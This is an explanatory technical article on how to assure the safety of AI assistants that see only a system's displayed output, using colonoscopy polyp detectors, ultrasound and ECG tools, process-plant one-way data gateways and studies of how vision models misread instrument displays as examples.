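# Safety assurance for AI assistants that see only a system's displayed output

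## What an output-only assistant is and what has to be assured

An output-only assistant is an AI tool added to an existing system without being connected to the system's internals. It analyses what the system displays for people, such as a video feed or a screen of readings, and advises the operator, who keeps control and makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools on camera images from inside the body and on ultrasound scans. Researchers have built related software that reads intensive-care monitors, cockpit displays and office programs.

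The existing system is the *watched system*, and whatever it displays for a person to look at (video, images, numbers, alarms) is its *rendered output*. Tools that see only this output are fairly easy to install, but their safety is hard to vouch for because they depend entirely on a picture that another company designed for people to look at.

### From display to decision

Colonoscopy is the best documented case. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's colon and searches the picture on a monitor for polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and endoscopists differ widely in how many they find. Software that marks suspected lesions on a medical image or video is called computer-aided detection, or CADe.

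With CADe, the chain from equipment to patient has seven links. The watched system is the endoscope and its video processor, which turns the camera signal into a picture. The rendered output is the live video. The *capture path* is the hardware and software that carry the rendered output to the assistant. In the recognition step, a neural network checks each frame for anything that looks like a polyp. The advice is a coloured square around the suspicious spot. The operator is the endoscopist, who examines the spot and decides what to do. The action is what the endoscopist does next, such as removing the growth, taking a sample or moving on.

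In other fields, the display is a drawing of numbers, so recognition needs an extra step. One such assistant, Queen of Hearts, works on electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* describes how the software first converts the image of the trace back into digital data, which the ECG machine already had. A network then looks for signs of a heart attack from a blocked artery and outputs a yes or no with a high, middle or low confidence rating. A colonoscope, by contrast, produces little data besides the picture. How much a tool loses by working from the display therefore varies a lot between fields.

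The operator sees the rendered output separately from the assistant's advice, so an endoscopist who ignored every coloured square could still carry out a full colonoscopy. Much of the case for the safety of these tools rests on the operator's direct view of the output.

### GI Genius, the running example

GI Genius, made by the Dublin firm Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, received its European CE mark in 2019. According to Medtronic's *GI Genius™ intelligent endoscopy module*, this was the first CE mark for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in April 2021, and an order, FDA (2023), places this type of device in class II, the middle of the three US risk classes.

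Innolitics' *GI Genius*, a web copy of the FDA's 2021 review, describes a box that sits in the video line just before the monitor. It receives the processor's video and outputs the same video with markers on top. One software module collects, crops and resizes the frames, another runs the neural network, and a third draws the markers. Other modules check the program files at start-up and log errors.

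FDA (2026) cleared the current version in May. When the box starts up, four corner markers frame the endoscopic view and a blinking green square shows that the system is ready. During the examination, a green square appears over any suspected lesion, along with a short sound. An unmarked picture can mean that no polyp is in view or that the network has missed one.

Doctors must not use GI Genius as a stand-alone diagnostic device or as a substitute for laboratory analysis of tissue when classifying lesions. It works only with standard white light and with equipment that the maker has tested it against. At the time of the 2021 review, nobody had studied it in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a history of colorectal cancer or an earlier bowel resection, and inflamed tissue may lower its performance, according to the review. Such restrictions define the tool's *operating domain*, the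 equipment, settings and conditions for which its maker has validated it. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it left clinicians to judge, even within that domain, whether a marked region contains a suspected lesion and what to do about it.

### Four ways to capture a display

GI Genius uses *pass-through*, in which the video runs through the assistant on its way to the doctor's display, so the marks appear where the doctor is already looking. But the whole procedure depends on that video, and added hardware now carries it, so the FDA requires tests of delay and image quality.

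A split copy of the signal avoids this. ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block, a tool for anaesthetists who guide a needle by ultrasound, plugs into the ultrasound machine's external monitor output. It puts a coloured overlay on nerves, arteries and muscles, as Bowness, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, explain. The overlay appears on a separate monitor, and the device summary at Innolitics points out that the original ultrasound view stays as it was. (The US device register, AccessGUDID's *ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block*, now lists version 2.0 as no longer in commercial distribution.)

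Surgeons have tried the same layout in keyhole operations on the stomach. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, fed the camera system's video through a recording unit to a laptop, which drew coloured outlines round instruments and organs. An extra monitor showed the outlined video, and users could switch off individual outlines to reduce clutter. Because the tool works on a split copy of the video, it needs a second screen, and it helps only surgeons who look at that screen.

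Both arrangements need a video socket. Where a device has none, a camera can point at its screen. Jeon, Ko and Son (2023), in *ROMI*, mounted a camera on a robot arm to read the digits on intensive-care equipment, partly because an earlier system, VentConnect, worked only with ventilators that had a display output. They tested their system only on a small LCD panel that showed random digits in place of a medical device. In a later study, *Streamlining data recording through optical character recognition*, hospitals in Hong Kong, Thailand and Australia took smartphone photographs of real patient monitors, ventilators and heart-lung support consoles, and software copied the numbers into a study form.

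Unlike those two tools, PMcardio, a phone app from the company behind Queen of Hearts, gives advice. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation*, a doctor photographs a 12-lead ECG and the app returns an interpretation. If given the patient's age, sex, history and reason for the visit, it also advises on what to examine next.

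The last method is a software screenshot, for watched systems that run on an ordinary computer. *CDST* (2020), a toolkit for testing cockpit displays, uses a camera to record real display hardware during a simulation, and screenshots when the simulation runs entirely in software. A second program then extracts the values from the stored images. The toolkit is for test engineers and does not advise pilots. Assistants that give advice based on screenshots are more familiar from office work. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes vision-language models, which take in both images and text. These models read a screenshot and answer questions such as where to click to change a chart type.

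### Why anyone would build a tool this way

Software may have to read numbers off a screen with a camera because there is often no cable to deliver the data. *Computer Vision for Continuous Bedside Pharmacological Data Extraction* describes software that reads images of infusion pump displays, because many pumps used for patients with brain injuries cannot export live data. Newer equipment may have a data port, but its data can still be hard to access. Jeon and colleagues note that some devices use proprietary protocols, and that only about a third of hospitals have interfaces linking bedside devices to the electronic patient record.

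Reading only the displayed output also lets one assistant work with equipment from different suppliers. Endoscopy processors differ internally from maker to maker, but all of them have to send a picture to a monitor. In *Pilot study of a new freely available computer-aided polyp detection system*, Lux, Banck and colleagues (2022) describe EndoMind, a research system they built from off-the-shelf parts costing about €2,880. A video grabber card let the same detector work with four processors from three manufacturers. The researchers complained that commercial systems are closed, which makes it hard to collect data and tune the algorithm to different processors.

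Another reason to use only the displayed output is to avoid changing an approved design. The 2026 filing for GI Genius gives some idea of what even a small change involves. Cosmo wanted to let the device run non-medical programs in the background, for jobs such as reporting, and to let users reach them from other devices. The detection software's performance did not change, but Cosmo still had to make a new submission to the FDA, with tests against 206 software requirements. The agency cleared it about a month after receiving the file. That is a short wait, but a processor manufacturer would presumably have to show far more to build a polyp detector into its own approved product. The manufacturer would also have to be willing to do so, whereas an add-on maker can use the video output without anyone's permission.

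Process plants have a similar problem but solve it differently. Pakala and Diedrich (2025) write in *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 "Verification of Request" concept* that plant control systems are layered and closed, and that new technology would ordinarily mean modifying or replacing what is already there. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, responded with recommendation NE 175, which opens a read-only channel to the plant's data and leaves the existing structure unchanged. This is *direct access*, meaning a data connection to the watched system's internal values. An operator whose plant has such a channel can therefore have an add-on adviser without using a camera.

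### Reading is one thing, writing another

Direct access in this sense is read-only. A follow-up NAMUR recommendation, NE 178, deals with external programs used to change something in the plant. The program submits a request, and the plant's side verifies it before any device acts on it. Sending data out also needs some care. Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* describes a related recommendation that includes a security gateway meant to let data out without compromising the core control system.

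A tool with no data connection to a system can sometimes still change it. GI Genius cannot steer the endoscope, but *Youtu-VL* (2026) includes a tool definition that gives a model screenshots of a computer, plus a mouse and keyboard to control it. Such an agent sees only displayed output, as an output-only assistant does, but it falls outside the definition used here because no operator stands between recognition and action.

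An assistant can also have a direct data connection and still only advise. In September 2026 Powerful Medical (2026), the maker of PMcardio, announced that ambulance crews with corpuls monitors would get advisory results from the Queen of Hearts model over the monitor's own data link, with no separate app. The same family of software therefore works from a photograph in one product and over a direct connection in another.

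### What there is to assure

*Assurance* means giving good, checkable reasons to believe that a system will not cause harm more often than a stated rate. The vocabulary comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains it for readers who work on AI.

*Validation*, in their account, is the work of showing that the requirements are the right ones: a system that met them all would be safe in the surroundings where people use it. *Verification* is the work of showing that the actual system meets them, and it has three parts. For a polyp detector, one requirement might be that the marker appears before the lesion leaves the view. Bloomfield and Rushby's first part, intent, asks whether the detailed specification, with its time limits and image formats, really captures that requirement. Correctness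 asks whether the software does what the specification lays down. Innocuity asks whether everything else in the box is harmless. The background programs in the 2026 version of GI Genius are a neat case of the last, since Cosmo had to show that a crash in one of them could not alter the detector's output. (Machine-learning researchers also use "validation" for a test on data held back from training, which is a much narrower thing. The FDA's 2021 review uses the word that way in places.)

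Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for *n* hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failure. Aircraft systems have to keep catastrophic failures below roughly one in 10⁹ hours, so testing alone would take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. Engineers avoid this problem by understanding the design well enough to be fairly confident that it contains no faults. With that confidence, *n* failure-free hours can support a prediction for about 10*n* more. Engineers don't understand neural networks this well, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the same prediction can be justified for a neural network.

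The limits of testing matter less in colonoscopy than they would in a cockpit. Adenomas are common, so a trial of 700 patients, like the one behind the 2021 authorisation, can measure whether doctors find more of them with the assistant. Testing can provide much of the assurance when the outcome is frequent, but it can provide little for a rare failure, such as the picture freezing at a bad moment. Assurance against rare failures has to come from the older methods.

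A *safety case* brings all this together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the top stands one broad claim, which rests on narrower claims, and those rest in turn on tests, measurements and analysis. For an output-only assistant the top claim splits fairly naturally into three:

1. The tool does not disturb the watched system or the operator's view of it.
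2. The tool's advice is good enough for its stated use.
3. The operator with the tool decides at least as well as without it.

The FDA's table of health risks for this type of device, in the review that Innolitics reproduces, has three rows that correspond reasonably well to these claims. One covers hardware and software faults, including poor image quality and delayed video. Another covers wrong or missing detections by the algorithm. The third covers errors caused by users relying too heavily on the device.

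The claims depend on one another more than a table suggests. The same review argues that, because GI Genius is an aid and does not replace ordinary colonoscopy, no group of patients is likely to end up worse off than under current care. That argument is sensible, but it depends on the first and third claims, that the doctor gets the same picture as before and searches it just as hard. The reviewers were themselves unsure whether doctors would search as hard, and they listed over-reliance after long use among the open uncertainties. A detector could pass every test of its accuracy and still do harm if doctors came to search the unmarked parts of the picture less carefully.

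## Capturing the output without disturbing the watched system

An output-only assistant sends no commands to the watched system, but it can still do harm, even if the AI never gives a wrong answer. The tool needs power and cables, and in pass-through it also carries the picture the operator works from. Any of these can cause harm, so the maker still has to show that the tool doesn't disturb the system.

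### What can go wrong on the wire

Delay matters because an endoscopist steers by the picture, and if the video arrives late, the tip of the endoscope has already moved. Altered pixels are harder to notice than a delay. A flat polyp may differ from the surrounding bowel wall only by a slight change of colour or texture, and a device that compressed or rescaled the video could blur that difference.

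A marker can also cover something the doctor needs to see. SKOUT, a competing polyp detector made by Iterative Health, turns its markers off when an instrument enters the view. According to Innolitics' *SKOUT system*, a web copy of the FDA's 2025 clearance, this keeps the markers from getting in the way of a biopsy or polyp removal.

If a box in the video line fails, the doctor can lose the picture, possibly while cutting out a polyp. Staff cannot safely disconnect the box at that moment. Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, warns users not to connect or disconnect any of its cables while any component has power, because this will damage the equipment.

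Medtronic also warns that GI Genius may interfere electrically with other equipment. Phones and other radio devices may disturb GI Genius. Users must keep the box and its cables at least 30 cm from equipment that carries a particular warning symbol.

If the assistant's box has a network connection, an intruder could take it over and try to attack the watched system from there. GI Genius receives its video over SDI, a cable standard that carries the signal in only one direction, so an intruder who took over the box could not use that cable to send commands to the endoscope's processor. The intruder could still freeze the picture, hide part of it or draw false markers.

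### Pass-through and split copy, fault by fault

How much each fault matters depends largely on whether the doctor's main picture runs through the assistant.

| Fault | Pass-through | Split copy on a second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Late video | The doctor steers by a late picture | Only the marked copy is late |
| Altered pixels | The doctor searches an altered picture | The main monitor still shows the original |
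| Marker in the way | It covers part of the working picture | The main monitor shows the spot uncovered |
| Dead box | The screen goes blank unless a bypass takes over | Only the second monitor goes blank |
| Electrical interference | Possible | Equally possible |
| Intruder in the box | Can alter the picture the doctor works from | Can alter only the marked copy |
| Detector stops, video continues | The doctor may take the lack of markers for a clear view | The same |

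The split copy does better on most rows, and its maker can show this largely from the wiring diagram, without timing measurements. However, if the watched system has no spare video output, the hospital needs a splitter, which is itself a device in the main line, although much simpler than a computer running a neural network.

The table is based on reasoning about the wiring because failure records are hard to find. Steinhäuser, Berzin and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing endoscopy video recording in routine clinical practice*, describe how three hospitals in Germany and the United States capture endoscopy video without compromising the main feed. They advise involving the hospital's medical technician in deciding where to tap the signal. The team in Würzburg also runs its own AI tools on live video and can show the results on either the main display or a second one. It has collected more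 than 9,000 recordings, but the paper does not report how many pictures were lost or damaged with either layout.

With pass-through, the doctor doesn't need a second screen, but the device's maker has to show by testing that the device does not alter the picture.

### Three bench tests

Cosmo ran three such tests for GI Genius before the 2021 authorisation. They covered video delay, marker delay and image quality.

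To measure video delay, Cosmo compared the timing of the same frame in the original video and in the box's output. The limit was 5.75 milliseconds. The FDA blacked out the result in its published review, but a later filing, which Innolitics also reproduces, gives 1.52 microseconds for the original device. New hardware in 2024 raised the delay to 29 microseconds, and FDA (2026) lists the same value for the current version. Some processors send a frame every 20 milliseconds, so 29 microseconds is about a seven-hundredth of that interval. The box must therefore be passing the picture straight on while the network works alongside, rather than holding back whole frames for the network to inspect.

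That is strong evidence about a box in normal operation, and the result is about 200 times better than the limit. The limit deserves less weight, because the FDA's rule for these devices requires an assessment of the delay but sets no maximum. An earlier version of SKOUT delayed the video by about 57 to 61 milliseconds, according to Innolitics, which is roughly three frames and ten times the limit Cosmo set for itself. That version was still the legally marketed device against which Iterative Health compared its successor, whose delay was too short for the test equipment to detect. Clearance alone does not guarantee a short delay, so a buyer who cares about it has to look up the number. That number covers only the box, and the processor and monitor add further delays.

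Marker delay is the time between a frame's arrival and the appearance of a marker based on it. Cosmo's limit was 120 milliseconds, or six frames at 50 frames a second. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200055/S001)* lists the method as a timing diagram of the whole sequence, from capturing the frame through running the network and drawing the marker to sending the result. Such a diagram is only as reliable as the processing times used in it, which depend heavily on the hardware.

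Krenzer, Banck and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-Time Polyp-Detection System with Clinical Application in Colonoscopy*, measured how much the delay in marking polyps depends on the graphics card. They built a pass-through successor to the research system EndoMind that displays the video and runs the network as separate processes, so a slow network does not hold up the picture. They then played the same recorded colonoscopy into the system with two different cards. With a high-end card from 2021, the network took 19.5 milliseconds per run, and the box marking a polyp appeared about two frames late. With a cheap card from 2016, a run took 307 milliseconds and the box appeared 16 frames late. In the example they show, the camera had moved by then and most of the polyp lay outside the box. A box could also appear after the polyp had left the screen, although they add that the delay matters little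 if the doctor withdraws the endoscope slowly.

A system can therefore easily pass a test of video delay and still draw outdated markers on a live picture. With a split copy, unlike with pass-through, the tool can delay its copy of the video until the marker is ready, so that the two match, while the main monitor stays live.

For image quality, Cosmo compared the original video with the box's output pixel by pixel. Two pixels matched only if their values were identical in all three colour channels, and the only differences lay under the markers. This is the most convincing of the three tests because it allows no tolerance. Any compression, rescaling or colour shift would have shown up.

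The pixel comparison cannot show whether a marker hides something important, because it excludes the pixels under the markers. It also doesn't cover a frozen picture, because the pixels in one are intact. The result applies only to the hardware that Cosmo tested. In July 2024 the company replaced the bought-in video card, which handles the picture, with one of its own design. It checked the new hardware against 38 requirements, which may well have included image quality, but the FDA's public summary reports a new delay figure and no new pixel comparison.

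### When the box fails

All three tests apply to a working box. Pass-through also needs a bypass in case the box fails, a second route that carries the video from input to output without going through the computer. SKOUT has a button that immediately switches the monitor between the processed video and the bypass. If the software detects an error in its video processing, a red X and an error message replace the green status box on the screen.

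This arrangement depends on a person noticing the problem and pressing the button. A fail-safe bypass would work without anyone's help, because its switch would return to the straight-through position whenever power or software failed. The video card in the newest GI Genius has what Cosmo calls an "active by-pass", but the 2024 summary does not specify whether it works when the box has no power. That gap is important for a safety case because clinical trials reveal little about such rare failures.

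The bypass can also fail. In 2025 Iterative Health changed SKOUT's bypass switch, partly to reduce the risk of a hardware failure in it. A maker who relies on a bypass should therefore test it by cutting the power, crashing the software and unplugging the input while someone watches the monitor. Hospital staff could repeat some of these checks before a procedure.

### More software on the same box

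A tool that was well separated from other systems when the regulator first approved it may not stay that way. GI Genius had no network port when the FDA authorised it in April 2021. A version cleared that July had one, though users could not use it. In January 2024 Cosmo moved the detector into a *container*, a packaged program that has its own files and runs alongside others on one operating system. The FDA's description of that version lists services for remote login and a new function, Procedure Highlights, which has no medical purpose and collects data for hospitals' internal quality programmes. The new hardware of July 2024 could run generative AI models, and Medtronic advertises it as able to host several AI applications.

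The May 2026 clearance, which let users run non-medical programs in the background, also opened the network, USB and high-speed data ports to users and to third parties that Cosmo authorises. Previously, only the manufacturer had used these ports, for servicing.

Cosmo kept several barriers in place. It alone decides which programs are available for the box. Only the detector may draw on the main endoscopy display, and it has first call on the machine's resources. The company then had to test whether these barriers hold:

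- Background programs must not affect the detector's speed, image processing or output.
- A fault in a background program or in a network connection must not change what the doctor sees from the detector.
- Nobody may control or modify the detector through an external connection.
- The design must deal with a breakdown of the isolation between containers, and with programs competing for the same resources.

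Capture software may compete with the watched system for resources. Krenzer and colleagues found that recording the video on their prototype put extra load on the graphics card and could affect the polyp detector, even though recording is a fairly ordinary background job. Containers share one operating system, so they separate programs less thoroughly than two computers would.

Cosmo reports that the tests succeeded, but the public summary does not describe how it ran them. The video delay and all the detection figures match those of the 2024 version, down to individual frame counts. This is consistent with an unchanged detector, but it is weaker evidence about isolation because the summary does not state whether any background programs were running during the measurements. A more informative test would run the heaviest permitted programs on the box, measure both delays again and report the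 worst values.

Each of these filings compares the device with the previous version, so each change looks modest. Over five years, though, a box without a network port became a networked computer that hosts other people's programs, and it still sits in the line that carries the doctor's picture. This does not make it unsafe, and network access can also help safety, for example by delivering security fixes. But a safety argument that relies on the assistant being isolated holds only for a particular version, so whoever maintains the safety case has to check it again after every update, even one that doesn't change the AI.

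### One-way paths in process plants

The problem is harder in chemical plants, where the add-on software reads data from the control system itself and a mistake could move a valve. Attackers have already reached industrial control systems. *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the Industroyer malware, used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016, and the Triton malware at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

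The industry's answer is the *NAMUR Open Architecture*, the overall design behind the read-only channel in recommendation NE 175. It divides a company's systems into three zones. The core zone holds the existing control system. The zone around it is for monitoring and optimising a single plant, and the plant's owner controls what enters and leaves. The outermost zone serves several plants and may sit in a cloud. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists further recommendations for the connections between the zones, including common data models and security gateways.

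Data leaves the core zone through a *data diode*, a link that carries information out but not back in. The strictest diodes enforce this physically. An optical fibre with a light source at the core end and only a sensor at the other cannot carry a command inwards. Diodes built in software are easier to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that one common approach, based on the industrial communication standard OPC UA, is complicated to configure and makes strict one-way flow difficult to enforce. The video cable into GI Genius is better in this respect because its one-way flow does not depend on settings.

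Anything that an outside program wants to change has to go through a separate gate, the "verification of request" set out in NE 178. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, demonstrate it on a simulated water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. An outside program asks the plant to shut off the water supply. In the full scheme, which Zhao and colleagues set out, such a request passes through six steps:

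1. *Authentication and authorisation.* The gate checks who is asking and what that sender may ask for. In the tank example, the sender may ask only to open or close the inlet.
2. *Request verification.* The gate checks the request against rules that the plant's owner has written, for instance that no required part is missing.
3. *Mapping.* The plant's side translates the request into a specific change, here closing valve 0041. The sender does not need to know how the plant is built.
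4. *Propagation.* The request waits in a queue until the plant's side fetches it. (The tank demonstration leaves this step out.)
5. *Acceptance.* The plant's side checks whether the plant is ready for the change. It might refuse if staff who have to be present are away.
6. *Mapping verification.* The plant's side checks whether the change itself is sensible. The tank's rule forbids shutting off the supply if the water is already below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels.

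If a request involves several changes, the plant carries out all of them or none. The gate logs requests and replies, so engineers can later trace why a change went through.

The gate can block only the unsafe requests that its rules cover. If nobody had thought of the water level, a complete request from an authorised sender would have passed and the tank might have run dry. The design by Zhao and colleagues also relies on trust, because an optimisation program installed on the gateway itself skips the identity check on the assumption that only the system's manager can install it. Cosmo relies on a similar assumption when it controls which programs may run beside the polyp detector. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they make the safety argument depend partly on the people who decide what goes behind the barrier.

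### The way back through the operator

The gate in NE 178 also handles only requests that arrive as data. Suppose the program in the tank example could not send requests and instead displayed a message advising the plant operator to close the inlet. If the operator agreed and closed the valve from the control room, the gate would check neither the sender nor the water level. The command would come from an authorised person using the ordinary controls, so only the control system's own protections, if any covered this case, could stop it.

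Every output-only assistant can influence the watched system through the person using it. In colonoscopy, a green square can lead the doctor to re-examine a patch of bowel wall and remove tissue, while a screen without squares can encourage the doctor to move on. Medtronic therefore warns about complacency and an eventual loss of skill among doctors who rely on the device too much, as well as about cables and interference. Tests of delay, pixels and isolation cannot detect this influence because it can occur even when the device is working as designed.

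## What the display leaves out and what the assistant can misread

Even if the capture path delivers every frame intact, the assistant can give bad advice because some facts about the watched system never appear on the display and the assistant can misread others. A developer can reduce misreading with a better model, but no model can read a value that the system never displayed.

AI models that interpret images have trouble both reading what an image shows and inferring what it leaves out. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the causes of 8,573 wrong first answers from 24 models on 522 visual tasks. In 53% of cases, the model misperceived something in plain view, such as an object's size or orientation. In 41%, it failed to infer something the picture did not show, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Faulty logic explained only 5%. The tasks tested general visual reasoning,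 so the proportions may well differ for control screens.

### What the watched system never draws

Whoever designs a display chooses what a person needs to see and leaves out the rest. The omissions that matter here are of four kinds:

- *Hidden modes.* A ventilator may show 14 breaths a minute both when it sets the pace and when it follows the patient's own breathing.
- *Rounded or filtered values.* Display software often averages a noisy signal. If a flow of 10 litres a minute stops for one second, a ten-second average falls only to 9.
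- *Off-screen pages.* Plant control systems spread their readings over many pages, and an assistant that captures the screen gets only the page that the operator has open.
- *Sensor-quality flags.* Many control systems store a mark beside each measurement to record whether it is good, doubtful or bad. The display may draw the number the same way in all three cases.

Good display design can close some of these gaps. Cockpit guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends placing a failure flag where the information it refers to or replaces would appear. A pilot then sees at once that the number is gone. An assistant for such a cockpit needs "no valid reading" as one of its possible outputs, or it may read the flag as a number.

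In colonoscopy, an assistant that sees only the display loses little information. It misses any bowel wall behind a fold or under stool, but the camera misses it too, so a data connection to the processor would not help. In a process plant, the assistant can miss much more, because the control system may hold thousands of values and the open page shows only a few dozen.

### When a hidden value leaves a trace

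A value missing from the display can still affect the values it shows. If a heater that isn't on any page is warming a tank, the temperature on the screen will eventually rise. Control engineers use the term *observability* for whether a system's internal state can be worked out from its outputs over time.

For a linear system, in which each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the current ones, there is an exact test. Let x be the list of the system's n internal values, and y what the display shows. A matrix A turns the current state into the next one, and a matrix C picks out the displayed part:

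x(k+1) = A·x(k), y(k) = C·x(k)

The first reading is C·x(0), the second is CA·x(0), the third is CA²·x(0), and so on. Every reading is therefore an equation about the same unknown starting state. Stacking the coefficients, with each semicolon starting a new row, gives the observability matrix:

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. If the rank is n, the readings determine the starting state, and every later state follows from it. If the rank is lower, some differences in the internal state never affect the readings.

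Take a system with two internal values, of which the display shows only x₁:

x₁(next) = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

x₂(next) = 0.8·x₂

Here C is [1 0] and CA is [0.9 0.1]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. The initial value of the hidden variable x₂ equals ten times the second reading minus nine times the first. If the display showed x₂ instead, the rows would be [0 1] and [0 0.8], with rank 1. Nobody could then recover x₁, because it has no influence on x₂.

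Suppose the system starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.8. The exact readings are 0, 0.18, 0.31, 0.39, 0.44 and 0.47, after which they peak at about 0.48 and fall back towards zero. Applied to the first two readings, the formula correctly gives x₂ = 10 × 0.18 − 9 × 0 = 1.8. But a display that rounds to whole units shows 0 throughout, as it would for any starting x₂ between 0 and about 1.85, so an assistant could not tell a hidden value of 1.8 from a hidden value of 0.

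Showing one decimal place helps, but less than one might expect. The first two readings become 0.0 and 0.2, and the formula gives 2.0. But each reading may be off by up to 0.05, and the formula multiplies the two errors by nine and ten, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.95. Using seven readings narrows the range to roughly 1.6 to 2.0.

The rank test therefore assumes ideal readings. It also assumes that the assistant's developer knows A exactly, which is optimistic for a closed system from another company, and that the assistant remembers earlier readings. An assistant that judges each screenshot separately gets no benefit from observability. The distance a hidden value can drift before the drawn value visibly changes is more useful for a safety case than the rank. In the example with whole units, that distance is about 1.85.

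### Why more training cannot separate identical screens

Suppose a control screen shows a tank level of 50. Either the sensor is working and the level is 50, or the sensor has failed and the control system is still displaying the last good value. The screen is identical in both states because the flag that marks the failure is on a page that nobody has open. Suppose also that the sensor has failed in one of every ten cases where this screen appears.

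A neural network receives identical input whether the sensor is working or has failed, so it gives the same answer in both states (or, if it has a random element, the same odds of each answer). Always answering "working" is right nine times out of ten, and no other rule does better. A million more labelled screenshots would only make the network's estimate of the one-in-ten failure rate more precise. That estimate is somewhat useful, because a cautious assistant could display a 10% chance of sensor failure, but it would display the same 10% whether or not the sensor had failed.

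Information theory has a general form of this limit, the *data-processing inequality*. Let S be the internal state, D the display and R the assistant's recommendation. If the recommendation depends on the state only through the display, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The recommendation cannot carry more information about the internal state than the display did, because processing can discard information or make it easier to use but cannot create any.

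The inequality limits the assistant to the information in the display, but the assistant can still outperform a person, because people don't use everything in a picture. For example, a polyp detector can mark a growth that was visible on the monitor but that the doctor overlooked.

One way to get more into the right-hand side is to let D be a whole history of screens. A working level sensor usually flickers in its last digit, whereas a held value doesn't change, so ten minutes of video may well distinguish the two tank states that one screenshot could not. This fails if the states keep producing the same screens, as with the hidden values of 0 and 1.8 behind the rounded display.

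The other way is outside knowledge, K, which changes the limit to I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D, K). For the tank, K might be a maintenance log, or the fact that the operator opened the inlet five minutes ago, so the level should have risen. In *Deep Ensemble for Rotorcraft Attitude Prediction*, Khan, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2023) added a view of the outside world by putting five cameras in a helicopter cockpit, three facing instruments and two facing the windshield. They trained networks to sort the aircraft's attitude into nine classes, such as nose up or level. The networks got 84% to 92% right from the electronic displays and 74% to 79% from a mechanical gauge. A vote among all 20 networks got 93.3% right.

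The networks' combined vote is only slightly more accurate than the best single network, and voting evens out random errors anyway. The windshield views also record the horizon itself, so they would still work if an instrument failed, an advantage the accuracy figure doesn't measure. Human operators often have similar information from outside the display. An endoscopist, for example, has read the patient's history and can feel resistance in the tube. An operator who relies on the screen alone lacks this information, as the assistant does.

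### Misreading what is on the screen

Reading a number off an instrument takes several steps. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) lists inferring the interval between tick marks, placing the decimal point and converting units. A mistake in any of them can produce a plausible but wrong number. In an example from *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025), a model mistook a multimeter showing 0.022 volts for a digital clock showing 00:22.

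Measured accuracy ranges from about 26% to about 99%. Much of the difference depends on whether the software was made for one kind of screen and on how clean the pictures are.

The best results come from software built specifically to read patient monitors. In *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors*, Chau, Le and colleagues (2025) tested such software on 2,098 phone photographs of several makers' monitors in a Vietnamese hospital. One neural network finds the screen, a geometric step straightens the image, a second network locates each vital sign, and a third reads the digits. The software read 11,892 of 12,002 values correctly (99.08%).

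That accuracy is very good for data entry, but the errors add up for a tool that watches continuously. A photograph contained nearly six values on average, so software that read such a screen once a minute with the same accuracy would get about 75 values wrong a day. Comparing each reading with the previous one would catch many of these errors, such as a heart rate that drops from 80 to 30 and returns a minute later. It would be less likely to catch mislabelled values. In 0.68% of cases, the system labelled a pulse rate as a heart rate, probably because monitors often show the two in similar fonts and colours. This mistake is mostly harmless because the two numbers usually agree, but a gap between them can be a warning sign, which the mistake would hide.

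Chau and colleagues' system also discards impossible values, such as heart rates below 10 or above 300. This removes many misread digits. As written, though, the rule would also discard a correctly read heart rate of 0, which a monitor may show when a patient's heart has stopped. That does little harm in a tool that fills in records, but an assistant that gives advice would need to treat such a value as a possible emergency and ask someone to check.

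General-purpose models do much worse on difficult pictures. In *InSituMeasure*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of them on 2,922 tasks with real industrial instruments, including pressure dials, oil-level gauges and digital indicators. Even in its best of five runs, the top model got both the value and the unit right in 25.7% of cases. Units were easier than values, presumably because a model can often copy the unit from the dial.

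Two of their findings matter more for safety than the average. When something hid the pointer or the scale, models often gave a confident value when they should have declined to answer. On oil-level gauges, which are read from the height of a liquid, many outputs were bits of nearby lettering such as "STOP". Of the wrong values, 20.7% came from pictures taken at an awkward angle, 18.3% from partly covered instruments and 37.1% from several problems at once. An assistant that takes a video signal or a screenshot avoids the awkward angles and the glare, but a reading can still be covered, for example by a pop-up window.

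Google DeepMind has had far better results. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a model for inspection robots that photograph gauges in factories. The model read 86% of the test instruments correctly, compared with 23% for its predecessor. It reached 93% when it could zoom in and run small programs to calculate where the needle lay between two marks. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a successor extended the skill to digital displays, rulers and other linear scales in July 2026.

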